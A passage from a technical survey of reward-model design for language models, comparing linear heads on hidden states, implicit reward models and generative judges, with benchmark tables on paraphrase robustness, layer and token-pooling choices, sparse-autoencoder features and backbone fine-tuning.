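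The implicit models' accuracy is near zero, far below the theorem's 50%, and the choice of wording may be part of the reason. Both paraphrases of agreement begin with "My". In training, half of the rejected responses began with "My" and none of the chosen ones did, so training tends to make "My" less likely as a first word. The test also has only two paraphrases for each attitude, or four possible pairs. The result is good evidence that an implicit model can reverse its ranking when the words change, but an accuracy of 0.02 isn't an estimate of how it would do on paraphrases in general.

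The experiment also didn't include a lexical classifier, so it supports the case against lexical features only by analogy. Such a classifier could use only "my" and "I" to rank the paraphrases, because they share no other words with the training responses. If it ignored capital letters, "my" would have occurred about equally often in chosen and rejected responses and "I" only in rejected ones, so the classifier would tend to rank the paraphrases correctly, for a reason unrelated to agreement. If it treated "My" and "my" as different words, both "My" and "I" would have occurred only in rejected responses, and the ranking would depend on small differences in how often each occurred.

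### Paraphrase, translation and a change of domain

A larger experiment used six chat models with one to eight billion weights each. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, and tested them on 200 others. They also had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses and translate them into French and Spanish. Of 40 paraphrases checked by hand, 39 preserved the meaning. To test a change of domain, they used mathematics and code pairs from RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, and pairs from RewardMATH, another mathematics dataset. The table gives average pairwise accuracy over the six models and three random seeds.

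| Test pairs | Head on hidden states | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The head was more accurate on all four versions of the chat data, and on the paraphrases it was more accurate in every comparison between models trained from the same starting point. But paraphrasing lowered accuracy by about the same amount for both kinds of model, 6.5 points for the head and 6.7 for the implicit model. Translation lowered the head's accuracy more, by 9 to 11 points against about 3. The head was already more accurate on the original test pairs. Razin and colleagues suggest that those pairs also test new wording,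 since they resemble the training pairs in meaning but not in their exact words. That is plausible, but the head might learn the chat data better for other reasons, which these figures don't rule out.

Training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH produced a sharper contrast. Both kinds of model were about 97% accurate on held-out pairs from the same dataset. On RewardBench mathematics, which Razin and colleagues treat in this setting as a change of wording, the head reached 98.8% accuracy and the implicit model 51.5%.

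However, part of the head's 98.8% may come from a shortcut, the format of the answers. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) report in *reWordBench* that every chosen response in RewardBench's mathematics pairs puts its final answer in a box, while every rejected response puts it under an "Answer" heading. When they swapped the two formats, the accuracy of reward models fell in some cases from over 95% to 73%.

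The head had no general advantage when the domain changed. After training on chat, it averaged 62.1% on the three mathematics and code tests, compared with 72.0% for the implicit model. On RewardBench mathematics, the head did little better than guessing. After training on mathematics, neither kind of model did better than chance on chat. On code, the head reached 60.4% and the implicit model 74.0%.

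The derivation helps explain why a head can fail here. The head's margins depend on dot products with the training pairs, and the difference between a good and a bad chat response may have little in common with the difference between a correct and an incorrect proof. The derivation doesn't explain why the implicit model did better, and Razin and colleagues leave that question open.

Lin and colleagues trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. The explicit model, which scores with a head, was more accurate than the implicit one. The task and the labelers were the same in both datasets, so the standard for a good response probably changed less than it does between chat and mathematics.

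### Other explanations for the gap

Razin and colleagues prove that a model can recognise correct responses without being able to produce them. This counters another suggested reason why implicit models do worse, which is that they are also language models, so training them to recognise good responses might require teaching them to write such responses, which is often harder. The team also tested their claim on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. On networks of ten points, the implicit model distinguished valid from invalid routes with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the head's 98.0%, but it didn't produce a single valid route when asked to write them.

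Two other differences between the designs could have caused the gap. An implicit reward depends on the hidden states at every position in the response, while a head normally uses only the last one. The implicit reward also subtracts the log probability that the original model gave to the response. To test these differences, Razin and colleagues used one language model with eight billion weights to train a head on the average of all the response's hidden states, and an implicit model without the subtraction. The pattern of results stayed the same, so neither difference seems to be the main cause.

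A separate head isn't essential either. The team tested a third design, in which the language model reads the prompt and response, followed by a question about whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability that the next token is "Yes". This is also a token probability, but the token is always the same, and its probability depends on a hidden state that comes after the whole response. On the paraphrased and translated chat data, this design averaged 66.6% and the head averaged 66.5%. In both successful designs, the score depends on the response mainly through such a hidden state.

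### Rewording still lowers accuracy

Scores carry over to new wordings to varying degrees. Wu and colleagues tested seven leading reward models with heads and found that accuracy dropped substantially when they changed the text in ways that should not affect the ranking. To try to reduce these losses, they trained one reward model in the standard way and another with a penalty for giving a text and its paraphrase different scores. The table shows each model's accuracy on the original pairs and how many points it lost when a language model paraphrased the prompts and responses.

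| Category | Standard: original accuracy | Standard: loss | With penalty: original accuracy | With penalty: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 5.0 | 90.5% | 1.4 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 6.6 | 66.4% | 6.4 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 11.8 | 78.9% | 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 4.9 | 84.9% | 5.5 |

The standard model lost a moderate amount of accuracy on paraphrases but stayed well above chance in every category. The penalty greatly reduced the losses on chat and safety, but it also lowered accuracy on the original pairs. Subtracting the losses suggests that, on paraphrased prompts, the model with the penalty was about half a point more accurate than the standard model on chat and two points more accurate on safety, but two to four points less accurate on the other two categories. The penalty helped more with other changes to the text, such as typing errors and added punctuation, where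 it reduced the average loss in all four categories.

A reward model can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studies models that judge from images whether a recorded behaviour carried out an instruction. Some were accurate on average but changed their judgement when the instruction was reworded, while others gave stable scores that were systematically wrong. Models trained specifically to give rewards were more stable than general-purpose ones, and the paper concludes that size alone isn't enough. This fits the derivation, in which the backbone determines which responses have similar vectors and the preference pairs determine which differences between those vectors affect the score.

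## Choosing the model, layer and token positions to read

A head can only use distinctions present in the vectors it reads, and those distinctions depend on which language model, layer and token positions the developer chooses. Before making these choices, the developer decides whether to use a head at all or to ask a language model to compare the responses in words.

### A head or a generative judge

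A head scores each response separately, while a generative judge usually reads two responses together and writes which one is better, often with reasons. The judge's verdict can depend on which response comes first, so careful users run every comparison in both orders. With 16 responses, comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons, or 240 judgements in both orders, whereas a head processes each response once. A knockout tournament needs only 15 comparisons, but the judge still has to generate text for each one.

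On accuracy, neither design is clearly ahead. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, list scores on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark of text responses, for reward models with heads and for chat models. Five of them are:

| Model | Design | Overall | Factuality | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8 billion weights | head | 71.8 | 69.7 | 60.1 | 94.2 |
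| Tulu 3, 70 billion weights | head | 72.2 | 80.8 | 67.8 | 86.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | judge | 72.3 | 82.9 | 65.2 | 87.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | judge | 71.2 | 76.1 | 70.5 | 89.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | judge | 67.8 | 65.3 | 53.4 | 88.1 |

The two heads and the best judge score within a point of each other overall. The smaller head is much weaker than GPT-4.1 on factuality, but the larger head nearly matches it, so the gap may come more from the backbone's knowledge than from how it produces a verdict. The judges date from 2025, and newer chat models may well score higher.

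A fairer test uses the same backbone as a judge and with a linear head. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) did this with the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, a language model that also reads images. On MMRB2, a benchmark of responses that combine text and images, the backbone scored 64.6% as a judge and 59.9% with a linear head. GPT-4o scored 59.7% as a judge. However, the head was trained only on image captions with planted errors, not on annotated preference pairs, so the 4.7-point gap doesn't show how much accuracy a head trained on preferences would lose relative to the judge.

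*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google, 2026) found that heads and prompted language models differed much more in cost than in error rate at recognising requests for help with cyberattacks. (A head on a frozen model is often called a probe.) Gemini already computes the hidden states when it processes a request, so the heads cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the prompted models. The weighted error rate, which penalises false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily, was 2.0% for prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.6% for the head that the team selected for further tests, and 3.7% for prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

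The team also combined the two methods: the head classified the clear cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the uncertain ones, about 8%. This gave a lower error rate than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. A similar arrangement could work for preference pairs, with a judge comparing only responses that the head scores almost equally.

A judge's written reasons can help a developer find the judge's mistakes, for example when it praises a citation that doesn't exist. But a language model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with its verdict. A head gives only a number, and explaining that number takes extra work.

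Both designs are practical at scale. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade reward model has a linear head. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed heads now running in user-facing Gemini, although those heads detect misuse rather than score response quality. These examples don't show which design most laboratories use.

### Which language model to read

Backbones range from models that have only been pretrained, such as the GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues used, to chat models such as the one in Nemotron-Cascade. In the agreement experiment by Razin and colleagues, the original hidden states of chat models did slightly better than those of models without chat training, but the task was too easy, and the difference too small, to show which kind is better for ordinary preference pairs. A developer can test several candidates quickly, because training a head on stored vectors takes seconds.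 The choice affects more than accuracy, because preferences already present in the backbone can influence the scores.

Larger backbones tend to do better. On VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of responses about images, heads trained by Li and colleagues scored 66.9% on a backbone with two billion weights, 68.0% with four billion, 68.2% with eight billion and 72.4% with 32 billion. The training sets differed somewhat between sizes, so the small differences between sizes mean little.

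An existing reward model can also serve as a backbone. Its hidden states already reflect preference training, which helps if the new task resembles the old one, but they may also reflect shortcuts learned from the old data. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier systems that added output layers to an existing reward model to predict separate ratings, such as helpfulness and verbosity, and then combined them in a weighted sum. Separate ratings make the score easier to interpret, but annotators have to rate every quality.

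The cheapest option is to read the model that wrote the response, because it has already computed the hidden states. Guo, Wu and Yu (2025), in *Reward Inside the Model*, developed a method of this kind called ELHSR, later renamed SWIFT. For each token t, it joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector. One linear function turns this vector into a token score r_t, and another, followed by a sigmoid, turns it into a weight g_t between 0 and 1. The score of the whole response is the weighted average:

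R = (g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + g_T r_T) / (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

The weights let the head rely more on the most important tokens, such as those in a decisive step of a calculation. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two functions together have about 270,000 parameters, while the reward models used for comparison have at least 6.7 billion.

The team trained the head to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using 6,000 questions from each dataset and eight solutions per question. They then used it for best-of-N selection on 500 other questions. MATH contains competition problems, GSM8K school word problems, and AQuA-RAT multiple-choice algebra questions. The table shows the percentage of selected answers that were correct, averaged over three generating models and over N = 4, 16 and 64.

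| Method of selection | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA-RAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one response) | 45.7 | 71.0 | 50.7 |
| Eurus, 7 billion weights | 51.0 | 84.8 | 46.5 |
| Eurus, fine-tuned on the same kind of data | 50.8 | 88.2 | 66.9 |
| Skywork, 8 billion weights | 52.9 | 85.4 | 70.2 |
| ELHSR | 57.5 | 89.0 | 72.8 |

Selection with the original Eurus model was sometimes worse than no selection. When choosing among 64 solutions from one generating model on AQuA-RAT, it picked a correct answer 27.2% of the time, although a single response was correct 56.6% of the time. ELHSR reached 78.0% in the same setting.

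Part of ELHSR's advantage comes from its training data. It learned from the same datasets and solutions by the same generating model, while the published reward models were general-purpose. Fine-tuning Eurus on such data was meant to remove this difference, but ELHSR still did better, by 6.7 points on MATH and less than a point on GSM8K. The two methods also differ in backbone, layers and pooling, so the comparison can't show how much of the remaining gap comes from reading the generating model's own representations.

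ELHSR was trained on correctness labels, not people's preferences. A generating model's hidden states may be a better guide to whether its calculation is going well than to whether its tone suits the reader. Scoring a response from another model requires running the backbone over that response, which removes the saving in computation. Further training of the generating model also changes its hidden states, so a head fitted to the old ones may need retraining.

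Guo and colleagues also found that ELHSR worked well when it read only the model's scores for possible next tokens, which some companies make available for models whose hidden states are private. Combining it with an ordinary reward model improved the results further.

### Recognising a good answer or an easy question

A head that predicts correctness accurately doesn't always help choose between responses. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained small networks to predict from a model's hidden state whether its answer would be correct. The networks were moderately accurate before the model began its answer, and almost as accurate when they read less than 1% of the numbers in the hidden state. At that stage the hidden state can only reflect the question and how likely the model is to get it right, so the prediction is the same for every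 response to that question.

Best-of-N compares responses to one question, so a signal that depends only on the question is the same for every candidate and can't affect the choice. Suppose a head gives 2.0 to every answer to an easy question and −2.0 to every answer to a hard one. It could classify most answers across the two questions correctly and still be useless for picking the best answer to either. Training on preference pairs avoids this, because anything that depends only on the prompt cancels in the difference vector.

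A developer who trains on correctness labels should therefore measure accuracy within each question. The best-of-N results for ELHSR are useful evidence because a head that detected only easy questions would do no better than chance at choosing among answers to the same question.

### Which layer to read

Reward models usually read the last layer, but a language model uses that layer to predict the next token, so information about the whole response may be easier to read from a slightly earlier one. Training the backbone along with the head can make the last layer more suitable, so the choice of layer matters most when the backbone is frozen.

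Li and colleagues studied this choice with frozen Qwen3-VL backbones of four sizes. Their training pairs came from captions that people had written for web images. The chosen response was the original caption, and the rejected one was usually an altered copy, in which "a red fence" might become "a blue fence". Other rejected captions had shuffled or replaced sentences, or belonged to a different image. A program made all the pairs, so annotators didn't have to compare captions.

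The linear head read the average of the hidden states over the response. For the two-billion-weight backbone, the head had only 2,048 weights. Training used a variant of the Bradley-Terry loss that compares each of the eight original captions in a group with each of the eight altered ones, giving 64 comparisons, 56 of them between captions of different images.

The team first trained quick heads on every layer, then chose a layer by accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench, a benchmark with human preference labels. The best layer was always below the top:

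| Backbone | Layers | Best layer, counted from the top | Share of the way through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 28 | 4 below | 86% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 36 | 6 below | 83% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36 | 12 below | 67% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64 | 12 below | 81% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 40 | 12 below | 70% |

In these quick tests, the best layer was 3 to 7 points more accurate than the last layer. Several neighbouring layers did about as well, so finding the exact best one matters little. Selecting among 540 combinations of learning rate and two other training settings changed benchmark accuracy by only 0.03 points.

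The gain was smaller on VL-RewardBench, which had played no part in choosing the layer. With full training on the 4B backbone, moving from the last layer to the chosen one raised accuracy from 57.5% to 63.3% on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, but only from 65.9% to 68.0% on VL-RewardBench. Accuracy on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, which test for invented details, rose from 70.0% to 77.4%, so accuracy on its remaining pairs must have fallen by several points. For GLM-4.1V-9B, the gains were 6.4 points on Multimodal RewardBench and 0.4 points on VL-RewardBench. The best layer for spotting a wrong colour in a caption may therefore not be the best for judging whether an explanation is clear.

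These results concern images and text together. For text alone, Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, trained classifiers on several evenly spaced layers of a version of GPT-4o to recognise harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and positive film reviews. A layer about 75% of the way through the model was roughly the best, which agrees with the range in the table. However, these classifiers judged single texts rather than comparing responses.

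The layer made less difference in a test by Guo and colleagues. They averaged the hidden states over each solution to a MATH problem, reduced the average to 50 numbers and applied a linear classifier. The classifier recognised correct solutions with about 80% accuracy at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The test compared solutions to different problems, so some of that accuracy may come from recognising easy problems, which seems possible even in early layers.

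Reading several layers avoids having to choose one. ELHSR read all of them, but a version limited to layers 16, 24, 28 and 32 of Llama-3.1-8B did almost as well, averaging 74.5% correct instead of 74.6%. The smaller version had far fewer weights to train and less data to store.

Reading from a middle layer also saves computation, because the layers above it can be discarded. Zhang and colleagues used the hidden state halfway through the backbone, which cut a model from about eight billion weights to 4.3 billion. They trained the remaining layers, so their good results don't show that the middle layer of a frozen model would be as informative.

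For a frozen backbone, a sensible starting point is a layer between two thirds and 85% of the way through. The developer can then use held-out preference pairs to compare it with a few layers on either side and with the last layer. The developer should measure final accuracy on a separate set of pairs, because the chosen layer tends to look slightly better on the pairs used to choose it. The developer should also do full training runs on the most promising layers, because Li and colleagues found that results from quick heads differed from those of full training by several points in either direction.

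### Which token positions to read

A response of 300 tokens has 300 hidden states at the chosen layer, and a head has to turn them into one score. The simplest method is to read only the last token's hidden state. This works well if that state contains the relevant information, which is more likely when the backbone has been trained for the task. A frozen backbone hasn't been, so its last hidden state may mostly reflect its prediction of the next token.

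Averaging the hidden states over all tokens, or mean pooling, uses the whole response. With a linear head, it makes no difference whether one averages the vectors first or scores each token and averages the scores:

w · (h₁ + … + h_T)/T = (w · h₁ + … + w · h_T)/T

Averaging the token scores gives every token the same influence, which can hide a serious but brief mistake. Suppose a false sentence takes up 20 tokens, each scoring −5, and every other token scores +1. The average is −0.2 in a response of 100 tokens, but 0.88 in a response of 1,000 tokens, close to the 1.0 of a response without mistakes.

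The evidence on whether to use mean pooling or the last token conflicts. In the one full training run that compared them, Li and colleagues found mean pooling 7.5 points more accurate, even though quick heads on three of the four backbones had done better with the last token. Tillman and Mossing found that averages did substantially worse than the last token. The tasks may explain part of the difference. A wrong colour can occur anywhere in a long caption, and processing the caption's final word requires little information about it. A film review's overall sentiment, by contrast, is often clear by the end.

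In learned pooling, the weight given to each token is learned during training. The weights g_t in ELHSR are one example, and Guo and colleagues report that they improved the method's results. Attention pooling similarly computes a relevance score for each token, raises e to that score and divides by the sum of these exponentials over all tokens, so that the weights add up to 1.

Averaging and attention both work less well on long inputs. Kramár and colleagues trained heads on short requests and tested them on long inputs that were mostly computer code. Some inputs contained a request for help with a cyberattack. The others were harmless and had a mean length of more than 900,000 tokens. The table shows how often each method missed an attack and how often it flagged a harmless input.

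| Method of combining positions | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, with long inputs in training | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring window of 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring single token | 0.4% | 7.8% |

The average fails for the reason in the example above. Attention can give a relevant token a large weight, but hundreds of thousands of irrelevant tokens with small weights can still outweigh it. Adding long inputs to the training data solved the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. Taking the maximum over short windows worked nearly as well without long training data. (Inside each window, this method uses an attention-weighted average. The single-token method takes a separate maximum for each of several sets of learned weights and adds them up.)

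Using the highest token score caught almost every attack but caused more false alarms, probably because a longer text offers more chances for one token to score highly by accident. In a model that processes text from left to right, adding text leaves the scores of earlier tokens unchanged, so the maximum can rise but never fall, and a reward model that used it could favour long responses whatever their quality. Windows are better suited to a separate check for rare, serious faults, such as a dangerous instruction in the middle of a long answer, than to scoring overall quality.

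For responses of ordinary length, a developer can compare the last token's representation, the average of the tokens' representations and a learned weighting of them on the same held-out pairs. Grouping those pairs by length is also useful, because good accuracy on short responses doesn't guarantee good accuracy on long ones.

### Asking a question before reading the last token

The last token becomes more useful if the text ends with a question about the quality being judged, because the language model has to gather the relevant information at that position to predict the answer. Tillman and Mossing call this prompted probing. After the text to be classified, they added a question, such as whether the passage contained violence, and an instruction to answer "Yes" or "No". They then trained a linear classifier on the hidden state at the position where the answer would begin, rather than using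 the model's answer.

The team compared the classifier that uses a question with one that reads the last token without a question, and with the model's own preference for "Yes" over "No". The question improved the classifier most when there were few training examples. With plenty of examples, classifiers with and without the question could outperform the model's answer. The model's answer is a strong baseline when there are no training examples.

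The classifier had its largest advantage over the model's own answer when detecting false answers to factual questions. But for this test the team kept only questions the model had answered correctly all five times or wrongly all five times. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising which questions the model tends to get wrong, so this result is not evidence that it could pick the better of two answers to the same question.

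Prompted classifiers also generalized relatively well to new kinds of text. Adding the question improved the results or left them about the same when the team trained on English passages and tested on other languages, or trained on conversations and tested on other text.

The method takes extra computation because the model must run again over the passage and the question. If a developer wants to judge several qualities, putting the question only at the end limits this computation, because the model can process the passage once and reuse that work for each short question. Mentioning the task before the passage as well gave only slightly better results.

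For a preference classifier, the added question could ask whether the response is helpful and accurate. The head would then be trained on the difference between the two responses' hidden states after the question. This would be close to the design by Razin and colleagues that used the probability of "Yes" as the score. The OpenAI experiments suggest that a head trained on the same hidden state might need few preference pairs, but they didn't test preference pairs directly.

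Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't improve the model's own answers and sometimes made them worse. A classifier that used both the head's score and the model's own answer was hardly more accurate than the better of the two alone.

### Raw vectors or named features

The individual numbers in a hidden state rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature then stands for one recognisable thing, such as profanity or computer code. In the version that Zhang and colleagues used, the calculation is:

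z = TopK(W_enc(h − b))

reconstruction of h = W_dec z + b

Here h is the hidden state, W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights, and b is a list of constants. TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction as close to h as possible and needs no preference labels. For Llama-3-8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, these settings give 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any text.

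The team's reward model, SARM, applies a linear head to an autoencoder's features, so the score is the sum of each feature's activation times its weight. A developer can see which active features raised a score and by how much. The team first trained the autoencoder on 50 million text sequences, using hidden states from the language model's middle layer at the ends of sentences. They then froze the part that computes the features and trained the head and the language model's layers below the autoencoder on a public dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs.

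The version with 4.3 billion weights scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, higher than all five models in the table near the start of this comparison and 1.8 points above Skywork's reward model, whose makers published the preference data. Replacing the pretrained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, and training the autoencoder on all tokens instead of sentence endings lowered it to 71.5. The pretraining therefore helped this design, but neither test put an ordinary linear head on the same middle layer, so they don't show whether features are better than raw vectors.

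*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an autoencoder to select a small number of inputs from the last token's hidden state. It ranks the autoencoder's features by how well they separate chosen from rejected responses and keeps the K strongest for chosen responses and the K strongest for rejected ones. It then projects the hidden state onto each selected feature's direction and feeds the resulting 2K numbers to a small neural network, which produces the score. The paper reports that this method outperformed most mainstream reward models on three preference tasks with less than 1% of the trainable weights.

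Sparse autoencoder features improve accuracy over some baselines but not others. In Tillman and Mossing's experiments, a classifier that used each feature's highest value over all tokens did better in most tasks than one that used the raw last hidden state, given enough data. Taking the highest value of each dimension of the raw hidden states didn't produce the same benefit. But prompted probing did about as well as the feature classifier with plenty of data and better with little, and adding features to it hardly helped. Feature classifiers also transferred less well from English to other languages. The paper cites several earlier studies that found little or no gain from sparse autoencoders.

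The stronger reason to use features is that a developer can inspect them and change the scores for one kind of response by adjusting a single weight, which raw vectors don't allow. Zhang and colleagues found the feature most closely associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight in the head. This raised scores for the preferred responses to safety prompts and left scores for all other responses nearly the same.

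The names of the features need checking, however. GPT-4o generated them from passages in which each feature was active. It described one feature with a positive weight as concerning communication, privacy and ethical considerations, and the paper labels it "Ethical considerations". One of the three passages shown for it fits this label, since it warns against asking for sensitive information by email. Another is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask", a stock closing line unrelated to ethics. If the feature is often active on such lines, its positive weight partly raises the score for polite closings. A developer can test this by adding the line to responses that lack it and seeing whether their scores rise.

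## Choosing how much of the model to train

After choosing a backbone and the hidden states to read, a developer decides which weights the preference pairs may change. Training more of the backbone lets its features adapt to the task, but it costs more and makes it easier to fit peculiarities of the dataset. From the least training to the most, the options are:

| Option | What training changes |
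|---|---|
| Head on a frozen backbone | The head only, from about 2,000 weights for a linear head to several hundred thousand for a small network |
| Retrained final layers | The head and the top layers, while the lower layers keep their original weights |
| Low-rank adapters | The head and a small correction to weight tables throughout the backbone |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight in the head and the backbone |
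| Fine-tuning with a penalty | Adapters or all weights, with an extra loss term that helps preserve the original features |

When a developer retrains just the final layers, the lower layers need to run only once per response, because their output never changes. But the retrained layers process the whole text, so the developer has to store a vector for every token. For a response of 300 tokens and vectors of 2,048 numbers, that means storing over 600,000 numbers instead of the 2,048 in a single vector.

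Low-rank adapters are usually called LoRA, for low-rank adaptation. Each layer of a language model multiplies vectors by tables of weights. LoRA leaves such a table W unchanged and adds a correction, the product of two narrow tables:

new W = W + s · B · A

Here s is a constant. If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it contains about 4.2 million weights. With a rank of 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so together they contain only about 131,000 weights. B usually starts at zero, so the backbone at first behaves exactly as before. The corrections have few weights but act in many layers, so they can still change the hidden states considerably.

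### How a new head can distort good features

A head normally starts with random weights. If the backbone trains at the same time, those random weights influence how its features change. For one preference pair, the Bradley-Terry loss pushes the two hidden states in these directions:

change in h_chosen = η · (1 − P) · w

change in h_rejected = −η · (1 − P) · w

Training moves the hidden states along the head's current direction, which at first is unrelated to preference.

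Suppose a hidden state contains one number for how well a response answers the question and one for how formal it is. The random head has weights (0.1, 0.5), so it puts five times as much weight on formality as on answer quality. The only training pair has the difference vector (1, 0), so the chosen response answers better and both are equally formal. A new pair of a different kind has the difference vector (0.5, −1), so its better response answers the question better but is less formal.

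The table shows the margins after training steps of size 1, assuming that training can move the hidden states of the training pair directly without affecting those of the new pair. In a real backbone, all texts share the same weights, so training on one pair also affects the hidden states of other texts.

| Steps | Frozen backbone: training pair | Frozen backbone: new pair | Trained backbone: training pair | Trained backbone: new pair |
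|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | −0.45 | 0.10 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 0.58 | −0.21 | 0.87 | −0.21 |
| 2 | 0.94 | −0.03 | 1.78 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 1.22 | +0.11 | 2.59 | −0.20 |

With a frozen backbone, the weight on answer quality grows until it outweighs the random weight on formality, and the head ranks the new pair correctly. With a trained backbone, the first step makes the chosen training response appear more formal, because the head already rewards formality. The two training responses now differ in formality, so the next step increases the weight on formality. The model fits the training pair much better but still ranks the new pair incorrectly, and in this example further steps make the new pair's margin slightly worse.

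Kumar and colleagues analysed this effect in theory and in computer vision experiments in *Fine-tuning can distort pretrained features and underperform out-of-distribution* (2022). Their analysis suggests training the head alone first and unfreezing the backbone only once the head ranks pairs reasonably well, which takes little extra compute. This removes the influence of the head's random initialisation, though the backbone can still strengthen any shortcut the head has already learned.

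### What adapting the backbone gains

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, compared a frozen backbone, an adapted one and an adapted one with a penalty. Their method for the third, called GRM, keeps the language model's output layer alongside the new head. Both read the same hidden states, and training reduces a combined loss:

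loss = (1 − α) · preference loss + α · text loss

text loss = −log sigmoid(β · log π(chosen response))

Here π(chosen response) is the probability that the output layer gives to the chosen response after the prompt. The settings were α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, so the text loss has a small weight. It lets the hidden states change but penalises changes that make them less useful for predicting good responses.

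The team derived this term by considering a policy trained to maximize reward while staying close to a reference model. The reward model should fit the preference pairs and leave such a policy little to exploit. The best policy for a given reward has a known formula, and substituting it produces two extra terms, one of which encourages a high probability for chosen responses. But the derivation assumes that the average reward of the chosen responses is zero, and the final method replaces the policy in the formula with a separate output layer, so the case for the method rests on its results.

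The backbone was gemma-2b-it, a chat model with two billion weights. The training pairs came from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data. The test pairs came from the same collection, from HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and from MT-Bench, which contains human judgements of chat responses. Both adapted versions used LoRA with rank 32, so the comparison didn't include full fine-tuning. The table shows pairwise accuracy in percent.

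| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Adapted | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | Adapted with penalty | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Adapted | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Adapted with penalty | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
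| 400,000 | Adapted | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Adapted with penalty | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

The frozen version hardly improved with 50 times as many pairs, even though its head was a small nonlinear network. Its features, or the way the head used them, must have limited it more than the amount of data did. The test may also have put the frozen backbone at a disadvantage, because it used hidden states from the last layer, which is often not the best choice when the backbone can't adapt.

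With 8,000 pairs, adapting the backbone improved accuracy on the training collection by 3.9 points but lowered it on HHH-Alignment by 3.7. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the random head distorted the features. Their explanation fits the worked example, but overfitting to a small dataset would produce the same pattern, and MT-Bench accuracy barely changed. With the penalty, the adapted model did best on every test at every size.

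The penalty also helped a larger backbone, Mistral-7B-Instruct, on the RewardBench benchmark. With a linear head and 40,000 pairs, it raised the average score from 68.2 to 78.3. Training without the penalty on ten times as many pairs gave 76.3. About six of the ten points came from the reasoning category, where the score rose from 57.9 to 82.5. Label smoothing, a much simpler change that trains towards slightly less confident labels, reached 79.7 in that category. RewardBench's mathematics answers also have the formatting shortcut that Wu and colleagues found, so part of the penalty's gain in reasoning may have little to do with better judgement of reasoning.

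Yang and colleagues fully fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights on one of the largest public preference datasets. It scored 87.0 on RewardBench, while another group's model with the same backbone and data but no penalty scored 84.7. This suggests that the penalty can still help when the dataset is large and every weight can change, although the two groups may have used different training settings. They also tested whether GRM remains useful when a policy is optimised against it, which is harder than ranking fixed pairs.

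### When a frozen backbone is enough

Sun and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about frozen backbones. They stored vectors from Gemma-2B and trained decision-tree models and small neural networks on them, including one network with fewer than 0.6 million weights. They compared these with a GPT-2 reward model and a Gemma-2B reward model with rank-8 LoRA.

The prompts came from the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF. Three language models wrote ten responses to each prompt, and an existing reward model labeled pairs of them in place of human annotators. The team could therefore control the number of pairs, from 500 to 10,000, and the share of wrong labels, at about 5%, 30%, 40% or 45%. Wrong labels were more common when the two responses were close in quality, as is probably the case with human annotators.

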